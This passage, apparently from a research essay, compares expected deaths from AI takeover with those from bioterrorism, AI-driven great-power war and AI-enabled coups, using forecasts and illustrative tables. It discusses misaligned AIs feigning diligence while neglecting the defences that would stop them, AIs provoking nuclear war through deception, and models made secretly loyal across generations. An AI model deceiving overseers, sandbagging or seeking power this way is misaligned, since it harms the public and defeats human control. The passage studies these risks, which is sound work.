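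Tom Davidson asks why AIs would side with one another rather than with humans. One AI could expose the others in return for a reward, and humans could use courts and contracts to make the offer believable. AIs plotting to break the law would have no such institutions, so they might struggle to trust each other's promises. Finnveden thinks humans would probably not offer a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Another commenter doubts that people could check whether a superintelligence was keeping its side of a deal.

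Davidson's argument is a good reason not to assume that all AIs would unite against people, but the loyal ones might not be strong enough to help. A commenter on *The Problem* says that if AIs about as good as humans exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the later systems will arrive in a very different world from today's. Defenders would have had years to use the earlier AIs. They would have much less time if, as Greenblatt expects, automated research produces four or five years of progress in one.

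### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

The best-known case for strong defences is Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was responding to the scenario's ending in which an AI secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered pathogens, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. He objects that the AI gains extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

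Buterin estimates that cleaner air would cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, that telling people immediately they were infected would cut it threefold, and that even a crude boost to the immune system would cut it 1.5-fold. If the effects multiply, the total reduction is 18-fold. An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 people in a population with no immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would just about stop it, but a tenfold reduction, the lower end of Buterin's range, would not. If tests couldn't detect a new pathogen, only the air and immune measures would help, and the reduction would be sixfold.

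He calls a full biological war with an AI extremely dangerous and doesn't claim that humans would win easily. But he argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already had a lot to lose. A terrorist who wants everyone dead might not be deterred this way. He makes a similar case for software, where developers could eventually use AI to find the flaws in critical code before releasing it.

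Buterin sets three conditions for this to work. Local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once. And it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

Kokotajlo doubts that these conditions would hold. In his scenario, nobody has learned to make AIs loyal, but the leading company believes it has. Its misaligned AIs would therefore design the defences, and they could appear diligent by working on some projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them. Davidson suggests asking human experts for the 50 best projects and checking whether the AI had left any out. Kokotajlo replies that outsiders could do the same with ideas for governing OpenAI. They would find that the company was ignoring many of the best ones, but would not agree that this proved bad faith. He accepts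 that the situation would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how much a small lead matters. Kokotajlo fears that loyal AIs six months behind a misaligned one would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that. Davidson answers that building physical infrastructure takes years, so six months is a short lag by comparison. His argument is good if the misaligned AI needs to build robots and factories before it attacks, but less reassuring if it can use a pathogen first and build later.

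Buterin himself says that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, so he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely that is and whether anyone trustworthy would be close behind. Buterin also says his arguments are more compelling if advanced AI takes longer to arrive, which makes them weaker for a takeover in the next few years than for one in the 2040s. The defences least vulnerable to Kokotajlo's objection are simple ones that people install before advanced AI arrives, such as air filters, which don't depend on anyone's loyalty.

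### Four combinations

Defences can be strong or weak against human attackers, and strong or weak against AI. The table gives rough expected deaths over ten years for each combination, leaving out wars and human power grabs.

| Against human attackers | Against AI | Human attacks | Takeover | Larger term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 25,000 | 21 million | Takeover |
| Strong | Weak | 25,000 | 1.45 billion | Takeover |
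| Weak | Weak | 50 million | 1.45 billion | Takeover |
| Weak | Strong | 50 million | 21 million | Human attacks |

For human attacks, strong defence means 2.5 million deaths in each extra epidemic and 0.01 extra epidemics over the decade, which is the specialists' forecast with safeguards. Weak defence means 0.12 extra epidemics, each killing 5% of humanity. The 5% toll is illustrative, and very pessimistic compared with past pandemics. For takeover, weak defence means a 35% chance, which is Shlegeris's estimate, and strong defence means a 0.5% chance, which is also illustrative. Both cases assume that a takeover kills half of humanity.

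Human attacks would account for more expected deaths than AI takeover only if people were poorly protected against one another but largely safe from AI takeover. This could happen if companies became very good at securing their computers and monitoring their systems while governments neglected public health. It could also happen if AIs turned out not to seek power, since expected deaths from takeover would then be small regardless of defences.

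If the danger from AI is low only because defences are good, weak biological defence undermines the result. An AI with no realistic chance of taking over might still try, and kill a great many people with a pathogen before it lost. Those deaths would count towards the takeover total. In the bottom row of the table, a 7% chance of a failed attempt that killed 5% of humanity would add 29 million expected deaths to that total, bringing it level with the total for human attacks.

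When defences against AI are also weak, poor biological defence adds far more deaths to takeover than to misuse. Suppose an effective pathogen raised the share of people killed in a seizure of power from Greenblatt's 25% to 40%, while his other figures stayed the same. Expected deaths from takeover would rise by about 280 million, more than five times the total of 50 million from human attacks. The pathogen might also make a takeover more likely to succeed, which would add more deaths.

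## Deaths from a great-power war that AI helps to cause

A war between great powers is the human-driven risk closest in scale to AI takeover. Nine countries already have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, whereas someone who wanted to kill billions of people with a pathogen would first have to create it. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. That is about 60% of humanity, compared with the half that Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill on average. Takeover can therefore account for more expected deaths than such a war only if it is more likely.

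Much of the danger of nuclear war has nothing to do with AI. The comparison with takeover should therefore include only the risk that AI adds. Deaths in a war over AI count toward human misuse, unless a misaligned AI provoked the war for its own ends.

### Reasons to strike first

Governments have sometimes gone to war, or considered it, to stop a rival from becoming too strong. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to prevent its rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. AI could create the same fear much faster. If one country automated AI research and pulled years ahead within months, its rivals might think they had one last chance to act.

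Even a modest lead in AI could look decisive, because leaders tend to think that whoever falls behind loses everything. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, but that leaders wouldn't tolerate having only 16% of a rival's AI capability.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt that this would lead to war: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Although it is hard to imagine either power risking annihilation to stop the other from training software, the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a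 government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of a preventive war is low. It also finds that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. So war may be more likely when one country has human-level AI and another is about to catch up than before either has it.

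### Nuclear forces and shorter crises

Nuclear deterrence works because each side could still retaliate after an attack. AI could weaken it by helping a country find the other side's submarines and mobile launchers, or build missile defences good enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that autonomous weapons could quickly disable the systems leaders use to give orders. A country that feared losing its weapons would have to react to more ambiguous signs of an attack.

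The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat such methods, even ones devised by a superintelligence. Nuclear specialists don't seem very worried either. In a 2024 survey, the median participant's forecast of nuclear catastrophe would not change if submarines became easier to detect. But even if Fearon is right, a government might strike first because it wrongly believed that its forces were vulnerable.

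New weapons also leave leaders less time to think. AI Frontiers describes missiles that use AI to evade sensors and defences, so the target country detects them later. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and decide how to respond, and these missiles could cut that to less than ten. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days, then had time to reject them.

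This is a more plausible danger than a government handing the launch decision to a machine. In a widely reported King's College London study, language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but no government has put a language model in that position. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers also cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Rendall and colleagues are less confident that every nuclear power would keep AI out of launch decisions, since the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them and a weaker state losing ground might find automation attractive.

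Governments could also misjudge who would win. They can count missiles and aircraft, but nobody can reliably measure a rival's AI or predict how well it would perform in battle, so two countries might both expect victory. Estimates can be wrong even for weapons that can be counted, as when Americans overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s.

### Smaller wars and the case for calm

A great-power war might begin with a smaller war that draws the great powers in. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, report that there were 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. During the Cold War, the superpowers backed opposing sides in many such conflicts without fighting each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this partly to leaders having hours to make decisions, and to patrons being able to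 distance themselves from the groups they armed. AI could weaken both protections, because faster weapons could leave leaders less time to decide, and systems that act on their own could leave patrons without a local commander to blame. Kempkey and colleagues judge that more small wars would probably raise the risk of a great-power war, but they don't estimate by how much.

In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), Burdette and three colleagues at RAND consider shifts in power, preventive war, accidents and some less familiar routes. For example, AI might make aggression more appealing by replacing soldiers, or leaders might start a war to distract people from economic upheaval that AI had caused. The researchers conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to contain crises and nuclear weapons still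 discourage aggression.

Their conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't settle the comparison of expected deaths. An additional 1% chance of war would count as unlikely by any ordinary standard, but if the war killed a billion people, that chance would amount to 10 million expected deaths.

### Sabotage that escalates

Attempts to slow a rival's AI project could also lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would expect it either to dominate them or to lose control of the system. Both outcomes would threaten their survival, so they would disable the project before it finished. Knowing this, no country would try. The proposal includes a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

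1. Spying on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including attacks on many data centres and threats to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the leading AI powers are already in this situation by default, and that it could be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly suggests that the threat of sabotage might be enough to restrain countries. Whether the arrangement prevents wars or causes them depends mostly on whether disputes stay on the lower steps of escalation. To keep them there, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, prepare cyberattacks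 so that they don't need missiles, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections.

Some of these measures conflict with each other. Training runs often fail on their own, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it hides sabotage. But a government could also blame a rival for an ordinary failure and retaliate. If cyberattacks did not work, which Rendall and colleagues consider possible, the only options left would be to accept the rival's project or bomb it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects the idea of great powers threatening to attack each other over AI, and proposes restraint, mutual assurance and resilience instead.

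The threat of sabotage could still reduce total expected deaths, because a project that never finishes can't produce an AI that takes over. If the threat added two percentage points to the chance of a war that killed a billion people, it would add 20 million expected deaths. If a takeover would kill half of humanity on average, the threat would prevent the same number of deaths by cutting the chance of takeover by half a percentage point.

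### How many people a war would kill

The Second World War killed roughly 80 million people out of a world population of about 2.3 billion, or 3.5%. The same share of today's population would be about 290 million, usually rounded to 300 million. That figure is a reasonable guide to deaths in a long conventional war between great powers, or one in which they used only a few nuclear weapons. It assumes people are about as vulnerable now as they were then. Modern medicine would save some who would have died in the 1940s, but more people now live in cities that depend on electricity and distant suppliers.

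A large nuclear war could kill far more people through hunger than through the explosions. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Crops would fail even in countries that stayed out of the war. Xia and colleagues modelled six wars producing between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot, and combined the losses from farming and fishing. They estimate more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from a war between the United States and Russia. Reducing food waste and similar adaptations would make little difference.

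These death tolls depend on how much soot each scenario assumes is in the upper atmosphere, and critics mainly question that assumption. To put that much soot there, cities would have to burn in firestorms powerful enough to carry smoke above the clouds, since rain would soon wash out anything lower. Critics doubt that modern cities, built largely of concrete and steel, would burn so fiercely, and some warheads would hit missile silos and airfields instead. The toll also depends on how survivors manage food, including whether countries keep trading. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* describes the 5 billion figure as a worst case. If Greenblatt is right that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, the toll would be below about 2.1 billion.

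Killing everyone would be much harder. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by Michael Vermeer in Scientific American, describes a 2025 RAND study of how an AI could cause human extinction. The researchers considered whether an AI could succeed through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, but not whether it would try. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Detonations over the most flammable places on Earth would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs.

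The study defined extinction as the death of every human, so a war that killed 95% of people would not have counted. It therefore provides little evidence about the average death toll of a nuclear war. It does show that nuclear war would not kill everyone, whereas a 25% chance that everyone dies contributes half of Greenblatt's estimate for takeover. To reach the same average without killing everyone, a nuclear war would have to be extremely deadly in most cases.

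### How likely a nuclear war is

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists, which the Forecasting Research Institute carried out with the Open Nuclear Network. In it, 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters estimated how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median specialist said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. If the risk is constant over time, those answers imply about 2.4% and 0.5% over ten years.

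A quarter of the specialists gave 18.5% or more (about 9% over ten years), and another quarter gave 1% or less. More optimistic respondents emphasised that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that killing 10 million people would take an extensive exchange aimed at major cities.

A forecast of wars that kill more than 10 million doesn't show how many of them would kill a billion. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, which included a question closer to that scale, the 12 nuclear specialists gave a median 3.4% chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least a tenth by 2050, or about 1.2% per decade. That is half the 2.4% that specialists gave in the later survey for a war killing more than 10 million, which suggests they expect around half of such wars to kill more than 800 million people. But the superforecasters' estimates don't fit together.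 Their 2022 estimate of the annual risk of the deadlier event was slightly higher than their 2024 estimate for a war killing more than 10 million, although any war that kills 800 million also kills 10 million. The two groups were not identical, and people are probably not very precise about risks this small.

More recent evidence mostly concerns war in general. In Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026), about 40% of the strategists surveyed expected another world war within ten years, and 43% of that group thought it would start around Taiwan. IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036* reports that 78% of all respondents expected nobody to use nuclear weapons in a conflict in that time. If everyone answered both questions, at least about 18% expected a world war without nuclear weapons. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities, so someone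 who puts the chance of a world war at 51% would count the same as someone who is certain of it. Nearly half of the respondents were American.

### The part that AI adds

None of these surveys asked how much of the risk comes from AI, but Williams and colleagues did ask about six policies, including an assessment of AI risks. The median specialist thought the assessment would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. Applied to the ten-year risks, those reductions are about 0.5 and 0.03 percentage points. They are only a rough guide to AI's contribution, because an assessment wouldn't remove all of the danger from AI. The forecasts also date from mid-2024, before AI systems could do most of what now alarms governments.

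Another way to estimate the effect is to look at the risk of a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make such a war more likely. In the 2024 survey, the median specialist gave a 25% chance that China would invade by 2030 and thought an invasion would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by about 2.3. On those figures, the ten-year risk would be about 5.5% with an invasion and 1.4% without one. If competition over AI raised the chance of an invasion from 25% to 35%, it would add about 0.4 percentage points to the risk of nuclear catastrophe. This probably overstates the effect, since forecasters would also take an invasion as a sign that relations had become worse in other ways.

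AI might also prevent wars. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could help countries monitor arms-control agreements, avoid misunderstandings and make promises that their rivals could trust. The relevant figure is the net change in expected war deaths due to AI, which could be negative.

Suppose nonetheless that AI adds two percentage points over ten years to the chance of a war that kills a billion people:

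0.02 × 1 billion = 20 million expected deaths

Adding two percentage points would nearly double the median specialist's estimate of the ten-year risk and make the median superforecaster's about five times as high. But a takeover probability of just under 0.5% would account for the same number of expected deaths. To match the expected deaths from a 35% chance of takeover, AI would have to add 145 points, which is impossible.

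The next table shows how many percentage points AI would have to add to the probability of a great-power war for war alone to match takeover in expected deaths. It again assumes that a takeover kills half of humanity.

| Probability of takeover | War kills 300 million | War kills 1 billion | War kills 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Impossible | Impossible | 29 |
| 10% | Impossible | 42 | 8.3 |
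| 3% | 42 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 14 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

If the chance of takeover is 35%, war could match takeover in expected deaths only if AI raised the chance of the worst case in Xia and colleagues by 29 percentage points. That increase is about 12 times the median specialist's estimate of the total ten-year risk of nuclear catastrophe. Counting only deaths from the seizure of power would halve all the thresholds. A war that killed a billion people could then match a 35% chance of takeover, but only if AI raised the chance of that war by 73 percentage points.

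The case that war accounts for as many expected deaths as takeover is much stronger for someone who thinks takeover is unlikely. To match a 3% chance of takeover, AI would have to double the median specialist's estimated risk of nuclear war, and each extra war would have to kill 5 billion people. To match a 1% chance, AI would have to raise that risk by only a third, with the same death toll per war. For someone among the most worried quarter of specialists, war could exceed even a 10% chance of takeover. If AI doubled a ten-year risk of 9%, and each extra war killed 5 billion people, the extra risk would add 450 million expected deaths.

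These comparisons are sensitive to the average death toll, and 5 billion is too high an average. If a tenth of the extra wars killed 5 billion people and the rest killed 50 million each, the average would be 545 million. Adding two percentage points to the chance of war would then add about 11 million expected deaths, as many as a takeover probability of roughly 0.26%. Even so, war would add more expected deaths than biological attacks by individuals or small groups. Righetti's model implies 120,000 extra expected deaths from such attacks over a decade, and AI would match that by adding 0.012 percentage points to the chance of a war that killed a billion people.

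### A war that an AI provokes

A misaligned AI might start a nuclear war to weaken the governments that could stop it, and it wouldn't need to control any warheads to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "fog of war machine", an AI that produces elaborate deceptions to hide a country's intentions or capabilities. A hostile AI could use the same methods to make one country believe that another was about to attack. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion that an AI could send copies of its code to governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. That could set off the kind of arms race that makes preventive war tempting.

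But an AI that provoked a nuclear war to gain power would destroy power stations, chip factories and data centres, which it would need at least until it had robots to replace them. A pathogen would leave this infrastructure intact. Vermeer's team found that an AI trying to cause human extinction would have to keep operating without people to support it. An AI that only wanted power would face the same difficulty if it destroyed the industry it depended on. Provoking a war therefore makes most sense for an AI that already has protected factories of its own, or one that expects people to shut it down soon and so has little to lose.

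A failed attempt of this kind could raise the takeover total considerably. A 2% chance that an AI provoked a war that killed a billion people, but failed to take over, would add 20 million expected deaths, as many as the example above adds to the human side.

War could also make takeover more likely without any AI having planned it. Kempkey and colleagues suggest, more tentatively than they argue their other points, that armies under pressure might deploy AI systems before anyone had made them safe, and that short-staffed governments might give those systems more authority. But a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would slow AI development everywhere, and might delay a takeover past the end of the decade.

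## Deaths from people using AI to seize power

Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and a ruler usually falls when enough of them refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this dependence and let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. It names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the people most likely to try, and warns that they could succeed even in an established democracy.

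### How AI could replace cooperation

The most direct method is to replace people with machines that obey only one person. Drones and robots could follow orders that human soldiers might refuse, and a general strike would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could also replace the supporters who helped with the coup. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak adds that AI officials would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government sent them after its political opponents.

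A chief executive who had replaced most of a company's researchers with AI could also order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation would pass this loyalty to the next, until the armed forces were using systems loyal to the executive. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their goals until they can act on them. Outside inspectors might not find the loyalty if the company's technology was far ahead of their own.

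Sole access to the best models would make both methods easier. Someone with millions of superhuman systems could use them to find gaps in constitutional safeguards, hack into the army's existing robots, or design weapons without employing anyone who might reveal the plan.

Barak doubts that giving AI a good character would stop people from using it to seize power. A model on a classified network has little information about the outside world, so it may not be able to tell a routine order from a step in a coup. He would rather ensure that oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens have AI capable enough to monitor the government.

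### Few deaths in the coup, more afterwards

The seizure itself might kill very few people. Marshall's *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004* lists ten successful or attempted coups in Benin between 1963 and 1995. Of the seven with a known death toll, the deadliest killed eight people. De Bruin found that coups led by senior officers are less bloody than those led by junior officers and enlisted men. That is mildly reassuring, since the people best placed to carry out an AI-enabled coup already hold senior positions.

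But a coup's recorded toll leaves out many of the deaths that follow. Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, count only people who died during a coup or as a direct result of it. Marshall's list gives 200 deaths for a failed coup in Angola in 1977, but the purge that followed killed thousands, and perhaps tens of thousands. In Indonesia in 1965, plotters killed six generals, and the army responded by leading massacres of at least half a million people. The codebook also excludes victories by rebels, so it does not count the Khmer Rouge's conquest of Cambodia in 1975 as a coup.

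The worst dictatorships give a better idea of how many people a ruler might kill after taking power. The last column of the table applies each episode's death rate to today's world population.

| Episode | Estimated deaths | Share of the country's population | Same share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 1965–66 | 0.5–1 million | 0.5–1% | 40–80 million |
| Soviet famine, 1930–33 | 5.5–8.7 million | 3–5% | 290–450 million |
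| Chinese famine, 1959–61 | 15–55 million | 2–8% | 190–700 million |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 1.5–2 million | 19–25% | 1.6–2.1 billion |

Historians still disagree about these figures. Estimates for the Chinese famine depend on how many people would have died in those years anyway, and on how many deaths local officials failed to record. The historian Frank Dikötter puts the toll at 45 million or more, but critics say he assumed too low a normal death rate and so counted ordinary deaths as famine deaths. The journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million. Scholars also disagree about whether to call the famine mass killing, because Mao's government caused it without intending to starve people. That dispute doesn't affect a count of expected deaths, since the government's actions caused the deaths either way.

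AI might make a famine like China's less likely. Local officials there overstated their harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports. A ruler who used AI to measure harvests accurately would know how much food there was. But that information wouldn't help people whose ruler was willing to let them starve. The Soviet government, for example, kept exporting grain during its famine.

Most dictators have killed a far smaller share of their people than these four regimes did. If one world ruler in 20 were as deadly as the Khmer Rouge, three killed 5% of humanity, and the other 16 killed 0.1%, the average death toll would be about 2% of humanity, or roughly 170 million people. Each episode in the table lasted about four years or less, so most of those deaths could fall within the decade unless the ruler took power near its end.

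### Whether a ruler would keep people alive

An average of 2% is far below the 50% that Greenblatt expects from an AI takeover, mainly because a human ruler would have reason to keep the Earth habitable. Many of the deaths in Greenblatt's estimate come from industry that makes the planet uninhabitable, but a human ruler would need breathable air and somewhere to grow food, and would probably want the same for family and friends.

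Rulers also tend to want subjects. In the comments on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, one reader argues that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want concerns other people. They might want to be loved or feared, but neither is possible if everyone else is dead. Another reader replies that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. This reader argues that Hitler protected his inner circle partly because he needed its cooperation, and that he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred. The same reader expects AI companions to be funnier, kinder and more attractive than people, so an uncaring dictator might not miss human company.

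The argument that a ruler would want subjects is much stronger against extinction than against mass death. A ruler who enjoys being admired or feared doesn't need 8.3 billion people and might be just as satisfied with 100 million. The argument that a ruler needs a livable planet has the same weakness, because the planet can remain livable after most people have died.

Economic research gives some support to the fear that people are less safe when their ruler doesn't need their work. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models when a group in power would choose to kill its rivals. In the model, mass killing is most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money, society is polarised, institutions constrain how the money is shared, and labour is unproductive. The paper's data on countries and ethnic groups confirm that oil, gas and diamonds matter. An economy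 run by AI could resemble an oil state in that whoever owned the machines would receive most of the income, and ordinary people's work would be worth little.

The comparison with oil states is weaker when it comes to sharing income. A government that has to share its revenue with a rival group can keep more by killing the group's members. A ruler with an army of loyal machines wouldn't have to share anything, so killing people would bring little extra wealth, and feeding them would take only a small part of what an advanced AI economy could produce. A ruler who could watch everyone would also have less need for the indiscriminate terror that past dictators used when they couldn't tell who was plotting against them.

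Neglect therefore seems a more likely cause of mass death than an attempt to kill everyone who isn't useful. A commenter on Forethought's report worries most about people outside the country whose leaders control the AI, and notes how little empathy people in rich countries now have for those in starving or war-torn ones. If machines displaced poor countries' exports and jobs, and the ruler felt no obligation to help, many people could die without anyone ordering it. But farms in those countries would still produce food, so deaths on this scale would probably take longer than a few years unless the ruler also took the land.

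### Wars of resistance and conquest

A contested coup can turn into a civil war. *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* (De Bruin, 2016) reports that about a quarter of civil wars begin when a country's security forces split after a failed coup. De Bruin argues this is most likely where several independent forces are stationed near the centre of power. Spain's civil war began this way in 1936 and killed around 500,000 people, or 2% of the population. The same share of the United States today would be about 7 million people.

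A robot army controlled by the plotters could make such a split less likely, because it would have no officers who might change sides. But if only part of the armed forces used AI that obeyed the plotters, the rest might fight back.

A war of conquest could kill far more people. *AI-Enabled Coups* is mainly about seizing a single country, but it suggests that the best strategy for ruling the world might be to seize the United States, or whichever country led in AI, and expand from there. The death toll would depend largely on the size of that country's lead. A ruler with a large lead might disarm other countries before they could respond, while one with a small lead would face nuclear-armed governments that had good reason to fear being conquered.

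The next table combines these sources of death. For illustration only, it is based on a 10% chance that someone uses AI to seize a country the size of the United States within the decade, and a 30% chance that such a seizure leads to control of the world.

| Source of deaths | Chance within the decade | Average deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seizure itself | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
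| A civil war over it | 2.5% | 7 million | 175,000 |
| Rule over that country alone | 7% | 7 million | 490,000 |
| A war of conquest | 1% | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Rule over the whole world | 3% | 170 million | 5 million |
| Total | | | about 16 million |

If an AI takeover killed half of humanity on average, a takeover probability of just under 0.4% would also account for 16 million expected deaths. Most of the 16 million deaths from people using AI to seize power come from the war of conquest. If that war has already been counted among great-power wars, excluding it here to avoid double counting leaves about 6 million deaths, which would match a takeover probability of about 0.14%.

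The total is most sensitive to how many people a world ruler would kill. If world rulers killed a quarter of humanity on average, the share of Cambodians the Khmer Rouge killed on the higher estimates, the total would rise to about 73 million, equal to the expected deaths from a 1.8% chance of AI takeover. If they killed 95%, it would be nearly 250 million, equivalent to a 6% chance. Leaving out the other rows, a ruler who killed a quarter of humanity would need a 70% chance of taking over the world within ten years to match Shlegeris's 35% chance of AI takeover. For someone who puts AI takeover at 1%, the same ruler would need only a 2% chance, so that person could much more easily conclude that human misuse accounts for more expected deaths.

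### Coups that end with the AI in charge

An attempted power grab might cause more deaths by helping a misaligned AI than by succeeding. In the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one contributor points out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them. They couldn't have many people supervise it, because most people would oppose the plot. If the AI were misaligned, the plotters would have given it an excellent opportunity to take power itself.

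Suppose there is a 10% chance of such an attempt, and a one-in-five chance that an attempt would end with a misaligned AI in control. That gives a 2% chance of AI takeover by this route and 83 million expected deaths, about five times the total in the table above. Those deaths count as takeover deaths, but preventing the coup would also prevent them.

A successful coup could also be evidence against misalignment. If AI systems seized a country and then handed it to the person who ordered the coup, they were probably doing what that person wanted. Another contributor doubts that this would be strong evidence, because a misaligned AI might use a human figurehead while it gathered more power.

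### Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeover

Human power grabs are a serious risk even though their expected death toll is low. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin rates a permanent worldwide totalitarian state as low in plausibility but moderate to high in severity. Martin bases these ratings on intuition and defines severity as the chance of an existential catastrophe. The report classifies scenarios that end in human extinction separately, so humanity survives in the totalitarian ones by definition. Barak says that rule by a few unelected people would be a bad future even if everyone were materially well off.

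Davidson (2025) goes further in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, and leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse. He mainly argues that AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than people do. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can monitor it far more closely than anyone can monitor a child. Anyone who seized the world is also likely to be worse than the average person, and might be sadistic or vengeful in a way that an AI with strange goals would not be. Davidson also worries that a human ruler would make enormous mistakes that a highly capable AI would avoid, although a ruler who followed AI advice might avoid them too.

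Davidson recognises that an AI that takes over is not a typical AI. Its developers' attempts to make it safe have failed, which suggests their attempts to give it good values may have failed too. Future systems may also learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity, with much less training in kindness or honesty. He still expects most of them to have goals that people would recognise and broadly approve of. Critics in the comments on his essay think this is far too optimistic, because systems trained by reinforcement learning often acquire goals their trainers never intended.

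Davidson compares how well each kind of ruler would use the future, which could include the resources of other galaxies for billions of years. Suppose an AI killed half of humanity (about 4.15 billion people) but then built a civilisation 30% as good as the best possible one, while a human dictator killed 2% (about 170 million) and built one 20% as good. The human takeover could be worse on Davidson's measure, despite causing far fewer deaths, because the difference between the two civilisations would last for so long.

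His argument does have some bearing on the death toll, however, because an AI with broadly good values would have much more than a slight reason to keep people alive. Anyone who accepts Davidson's view of AI should therefore expect fewer deaths from a takeover than Greenblatt does. If the average toll fell from 50% of the population to 10%, a 35% chance of takeover would mean about 290 million expected deaths, which is still 18 times the illustrative total for human power grabs.

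## What forecasting panels say, and how the time horizon changes the ranking

Most of the probabilities so far are one person's estimate or come from a survey about a single danger. A fairer comparison would have the same people rate takeover and misuse on the same scale. The closest to this is the survey that produced the 12% figure for dangerous capabilities mentioned earlier, in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks from AI (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

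### The Delphi study

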